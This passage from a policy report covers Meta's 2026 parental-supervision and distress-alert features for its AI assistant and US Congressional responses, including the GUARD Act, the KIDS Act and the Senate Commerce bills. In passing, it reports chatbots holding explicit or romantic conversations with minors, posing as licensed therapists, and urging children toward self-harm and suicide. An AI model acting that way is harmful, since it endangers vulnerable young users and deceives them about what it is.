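With the characters suspended, Meta's remaining measures in 2026 concerned the assistant. In April, it began showing parents who supervise a teenager's account the topics the teenager had raised with Meta AI over the previous seven days, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). The feature sorts conversations into categories such as School, Entertainment, and Health and Wellbeing, which parents can open for more detail, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Parents see at most ten topics at a time, and the teenager can see the same list. Parents cannot see the teenager's messages or the assistant's replies, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

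Showing parents only the topics of conversations gives teenagers some privacy, and without it they may not ask about their health. But the failures that started the campaign were in the assistant's replies. A parent who saw only the topics of ParentsTogether Action's test conversation might have learned that a 14-year-old had asked about clothes or dating, but not how the assistant had answered.

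On July 16, Meta added alerts for supervising parents when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The assistant already directed these teenagers to helplines and encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported that an AI system now flags risky conversations and a person reviews each one before Meta notifies the parent. The alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta also extended its "Limited Content" setting, a stricter option parents can choose, to conversations with the assistant.

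The alerts address a more serious danger than the topic list does, and they do not rely on a parent remembering to look. But they reach only parents who have turned on supervision. They respond to what the teenager writes, so they might miss a harmful reply to an innocent question.

In October, Meta extended parental supervision to the standalone Meta AI app, where parents can see topics and choose the Limited Content setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the expansion as global. Before the change, a supervised teenager could have avoided the topic list by switching apps.

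In April, Golin said that Meta was "once again putting the burden on parents" and should "pull the plug on chatbots for minors". This restated the demand of the May letter, but in words that clearly covered the assistant. Fairplay responded more warmly to the July alerts. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at the group, called them "a step in the right direction" but doubted they would work as advertised, citing the failures that Fairplay and others had found in Instagram's safety tools. Fairplay wanted a law requiring chatbots to be safe by design. The objection about burden is strongest for teenagers whose parents don't know that supervision exists or don't have time for it, because the new tools do nothing for those teenagers. They still get the default protections, including the new training and the "13+" content setting, so Meta has not left everything to parents.

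Meta argues that teenagers should keep access to the assistant because it offers "helpful information and educational opportunities" with protections suited to their age. The argument has some merit. A teenager who wants help with an essay is in a different position from one who wants a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and a ban on Meta AI could send both to another company's product. Biedscheid accepted a similar argument about age checks, reasoning that strict barriers on Meta alone would push users to other platforms. Other companies have different age rules. ABC News reported that OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with parental consent, while Anthropic restricts Claude to adults.

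The weakness in Meta's case is that the company treats the assistant as safe and the characters as risky. Both run on the same technology, and the Journal, ParentsTogether Action and Common Sense Media all found serious failures in the assistant itself. Meta could answer these findings by publishing test results from after August 2025 for teenagers' accounts, along with the rules it tested against.

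## What did Congress do about it?

Congress investigated Meta and produced several bills on chatbots and minors, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The strictest, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for under-18s. It cleared a Senate committee in April 2026 but does not appear to have reached a full Senate vote. The House passed a package with much weaker chatbot rules.

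### The House letter of May 2025

Within weeks of the coalition's demand, Representative Kathy Castor of Florida and five other House Democrats (Jake Auchincloss, Debbie Dingell, Doris Matsui, Kim Schrier and Lori Trahan) wrote to Zuckerberg. They urged him to stop offering "all AI-powered social companion bots" to under-18s and to withdraw any companion that "simulates the likeness of a child or teen". Both phrases appear word for word in the letter that Fairplay led.

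The coalition wrote first, on May 7. In *U.S. Rep. Kathy Castor Leads Colleagues in Urging Meta Halt Deployment*, Castor's office mentioned a recent committee hearing, held while House Republicans were advancing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that they had proposed in mid-May. On June 2, Bakich (2025), in *Castor Urges Meta to Halt Deployment of AI Companions for Kids*, called the representatives' letter recent. The representatives therefore probably wrote between mid-May and June 2, and they or their staff probably worked from the coalition's text, although they did not credit it.

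They also demanded that Meta explain what training had led its companions to have explicit conversations with users known to be minors, hand over staff warnings and any research on mental health, and list every companion that imitated minors or might appeal to them. They set a deadline of June 6, and no reply from Meta appears to be public. In a letter also dated June 6, four Democratic senators complained to Meta about chatbots posing as licensed therapists, 404 Media reported.

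### The response to the Reuters report

Hawley could act on his call for an investigation because he chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. On August 15, he told Zuckerberg that the subcommittee would examine whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation or deception of children, and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He demanded every version of the Content Risk Standards, a list of the products they governed, safety reviews and incident logs involving minors, and drafts of Meta's public statements. Meta missed his September 19 deadline but later began to hand over documents. The drafting history of the standards does not appear to have become public.

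Four days after his own letter, Hawley joined nine other senators in a letter led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. The senators asked Meta to answer eleven questions by September 1 (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2025). They asked Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots from attempting romantic relationships with children. They also asked who had approved the original policies, how long under-18s should spend with a chatbot, and whether Meta would rule out targeted advertising to minors. They requested the updated policies, which Gardner had asked Meta to publish, but did not ask Meta to withdraw its chatbots from minors.

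No written reply from Meta appears to be public. Its interim changes later that month did answer the first question in substance.

On September 8, Markey went further and asked Meta to bar minors from its AI chatbots until it could show that the chatbots would not endanger children's privacy or safety. Unlike the coalition, he gave Meta a way to restore minors' access, but his demand clearly covered the Meta AI assistant, which the coalition's wording had left in doubt. He also requested the Content Risk Standards, an account of how staff added examples to them, and confirmation of whether red-teamers had access to the document. He asked for answers by September 29, and again none appears to be public.

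Markey had first asked Meta in September 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and that time the company replied. In a letter of October 25, Meta (2023) told him that the new features were open to people aged 13 and over, that it was testing and retraining its models to keep them suitable for that age group, and that it would notify parents when a teenager first used an AI assistant or character. Kevin Martin, Meta's vice-president for North America policy, did not address the request to exclude minors. Markey had also asked whether Meta had studied the emotional effects of chatbots on young users. Martin listed safeguards and advisory councils but did not say whether any such study existed.

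Martin was more direct about data, calling it "imperative" to build models on data from teenagers as well as adults, partly so that Meta could learn how teenagers might misuse them. Markey raised the use of data again in 2025, after Zuckerberg suggested that people without a therapist would have an AI. Markey objected that no legitimate therapist would use a patient's disclosures that way.

On August 25, 44 attorneys general also warned 11 companies, including Meta, that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. The attorneys general argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is not excused when a machine does it. The Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry in September.

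### The September hearing

Hawley's subcommittee heard from three parents on September 16, 2025. Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). In Hawley's summary, the parents described chatbots that mocked a child's faith, urged children to cut themselves and groomed them to suicide.

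The parents' own cases involved Character.AI and ChatGPT, so their testimony was more about the industry than about Meta. Hawley likewise widened his investigation, which had begun with Meta's rulebook, to cover AI chatbots in general. Two days after the parents testified, he demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap by October 17. The bill he introduced the following month also applied to chatbots across the industry.

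### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, with the Republican Katie Britt and the Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require disclosure that a companion is neither human nor a qualified professional, and create new crimes for companies that knowingly offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content.

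Some of the sponsors' statistics were shaky. Hawley said that more than 70% of American children "are now using" these products, and Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship. They may have been relying on the Common Sense Media survey that Markey cited, which found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That figure doesn't show how many still use one or use it in place of friends.

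The ban depends on what counts as an AI companion. The original bill covered chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are designed to facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Hawley then offered the committee a replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). When the committee approved the bill, the ban applied to companions that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

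Campaigners and civil libertarians disagreed about how broad the bill's definition should be. Fairplay praised Hawley's efforts when he introduced the bill but wanted a stronger definition that would protect users from the "wide array" of chatbots causing harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that even the narrower version could cover a customer service bot that recognises frustration and responds sympathetically.

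The ban would almost certainly cover Meta's AI characters, but it is unclear whether it would cover Meta AI. Medill News Service reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which minors could still use. If Meta AI is classed with ChatGPT, the ban would mostly make Meta's suspension of the characters for teenagers permanent. The criminal penalties are broader, because they cover any AI chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicits them to commit self-harm or violence. But they would not clearly apply to a general assistant whose conversations with minors were romantic but not explicit.

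The other main provisions concern age checks, disclosure and fines:

- **Age verification.** Companies would have to use a "reasonable age verification" system before someone could talk to an AI companion, and to repeat the checks. The Record described users producing identity documents, biometric identifiers or financial data. Medill News Service reported that the requirement extends to all chatbots, which is also how the stated purpose of Hawley's substitute reads.
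- **Disclosure.** Chatbots would have to tell users of all ages that they are not human or licensed professionals, before and during a conversation. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* put the interval at 30 minutes.
- **Civil penalties.** The revised bill raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Federal and state attorneys general would enforce it, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

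The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Representatives Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Republican, introduced a House version the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Senate bill went onto the calendar in May. By late June it had nineteen cosponsors and was still waiting for a vote, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

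It is unclear whether Heat Initiative endorsed the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the largest technology companies, counted more than 60 supporting organisations on the day of the committee vote, and Heat Initiative may have been one of them. Hawley's announcements of the bill's introduction and committee approval do not mention the group. Support would have been consistent with the May letter and with the call for stricter age checks in its report on Character.AI, but neither is an endorsement of this bill.

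### The dispute over age checks

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults' ages too. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that does not take positions on bills, told Medill News Service that checking ages usually involves biometrics or government identity documents. Age verification then becomes identity verification, and people can no longer speak anonymously. Her examples were a political dissenter and someone asking about a sensitive medical problem. EFF said that collections of identity data attract hackers and that repeated checks increase the exposure.

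EFF also expected companies to block more than the law required. Faced with large fines and a definition based on terms such as "emotional interaction", a cautious company might bar minors from any chatbot that could qualify. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, went further, calling the bill a ban on children using chatbots at all and saying it cuts parents out of the decision. Hawley denies that it bans children from chatbots. Both could be right, because companies could respond to a ban on companion chatbots by excluding children from all chatbots.

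Some senators who voted for the bill also had doubts about it. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, raised the privacy and security risks of age verification and called it an area to "fine tune". Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted changes to what he saw as a total ban, and cited a Texas school that uses AI in teaching. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, warned that a generation without access to these tools would lack the skills to use them. That concern is reasonable for general assistants but much weaker for chatbots that role-play as a teenager's boyfriend.

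The sponsors answered that the bill was narrow and that the companies could no longer be trusted. Hawley called it a "targeted, tailored effort". Blumenthal predicted that the companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists", invoke the First Amendment and free enterprise, and say "trust us". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute thought the government could win in court, because a chatbot's output has a weaker claim to free-speech protection than social media posts.

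Blumenthal's reply works against a company asking to regulate itself, but it does little to address Huddleston's and EFF's concern that adults would have to hand over identity documents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the bill as requiring "privacy-preserving" verification. That requirement responds more directly to their concern, but Padilla evidently thought it was unfinished. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites in 2025, which helps the sponsors somewhat, but a general chatbot is a harder case because most of what it produces is lawful for children to read.

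In August 2025, before Hawley introduced the bill, Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX Center worried that lawmakers would rely too heavily on age limits and leave adults with few safeguards. Responding to the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, who had set out to meet a Meta chatbot, he told Hendrix that vulnerability is not limited to children. Mahari did not want a wholesale ban. He preferred rules on design, such as stepping in when someone spends more than a certain amount of time with a companion.

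The GUARD Act fits Mahari's worry quite closely. It would give adults mainly disclosures, and he doubted that these do much. He argued that most users already know an AI companion is not human, and that a chatbot can contradict its own disclaimer. The sponsors could reply that a law protecting children first is better than none, and Britt did call the bill a "first step".

### The House package

On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267–117 for the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combines 14 measures. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes the chatbot rules, which come from the SAFE BOTs Act. With minors, a chatbot could not claim to be a licensed professional. It would have to disclose that it is not a person at the start of a session and whenever a user asks, provide suicide and crisis hotline details, and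 suggest a break after three hours. Other parts of the package would have the Federal Trade Commission produce educational material on chatbots and would order a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health.

The package would let minors keep using AI companions and would not require chatbot providers to verify ages. Providers would need policies to address harms including sexual exploitation and abuse, but this requirement probably would not cover a romantic conversation that never became explicit. Rep. Kim Schrier, who had signed Castor's letter demanding that Meta withdraw companions from minors, included the SAFE BOTs Act in her summary of the package. Her office noted that she had co-led a similar bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals with users of any age, which would partly address Mahari's point about adults.

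The package immediately met resistance in the Senate, where Blackburn and Blumenthal called it a "pale imitation" of accountability in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). They objected mainly that the House had removed the "duty of care" from their Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors. The dispute is more about social media than chatbots, but the package also contains the chatbot rules.

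### The Senate Commerce Committee's bills

On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved two chatbot bills by voice vote, along with the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill on AI toys, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz, Schatz and two other senators, would require parental consent for a teenager to open an account and let parents oversee its use through a family account. Companies would have to apply the most protective settings by default, make reasonable efforts to keep obscene material from minors, and alert parents on linked accounts when a child is suicidal. Parents could also set time limits and switch off notifications and reward features, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

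Much of this resembles the supervision that Meta had introduced by then. The large difference is that Meta's tools do nothing until a parent turns on supervision, whereas the CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent before a teenager could start using a chatbot. Fairplay's complaint that such tools put the burden on parents would still apply, since a parent could consent to an AI companion that the GUARD Act would forbid.

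Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can keep and use what a child tells it. Cruz wanted to let parents choose longer retention, because memory helps with tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. According to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the bill also includes protections against training AI on minors' data, the practice Martin had defended to Markey in 2023. The committee removed individuals' right to sue from the bill, so families would have to rely on officials to enforce it.

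### The defence bill

By November, senators were hoping to pass online-safety measures as part of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential. The one included in a package of amendments to the Senate's version came from Hawley and Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, and would penalise certain platforms that fail to report child abuse images, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The measure is not specifically about chatbots, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's sexual role-play with a child would count as abuse under it.

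Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress on November 17 to pass the defence bill before the session ends. The GUARD Act, the KIDS Act and the Commerce Committee's bills will also lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their supporters would then have to introduce them again.
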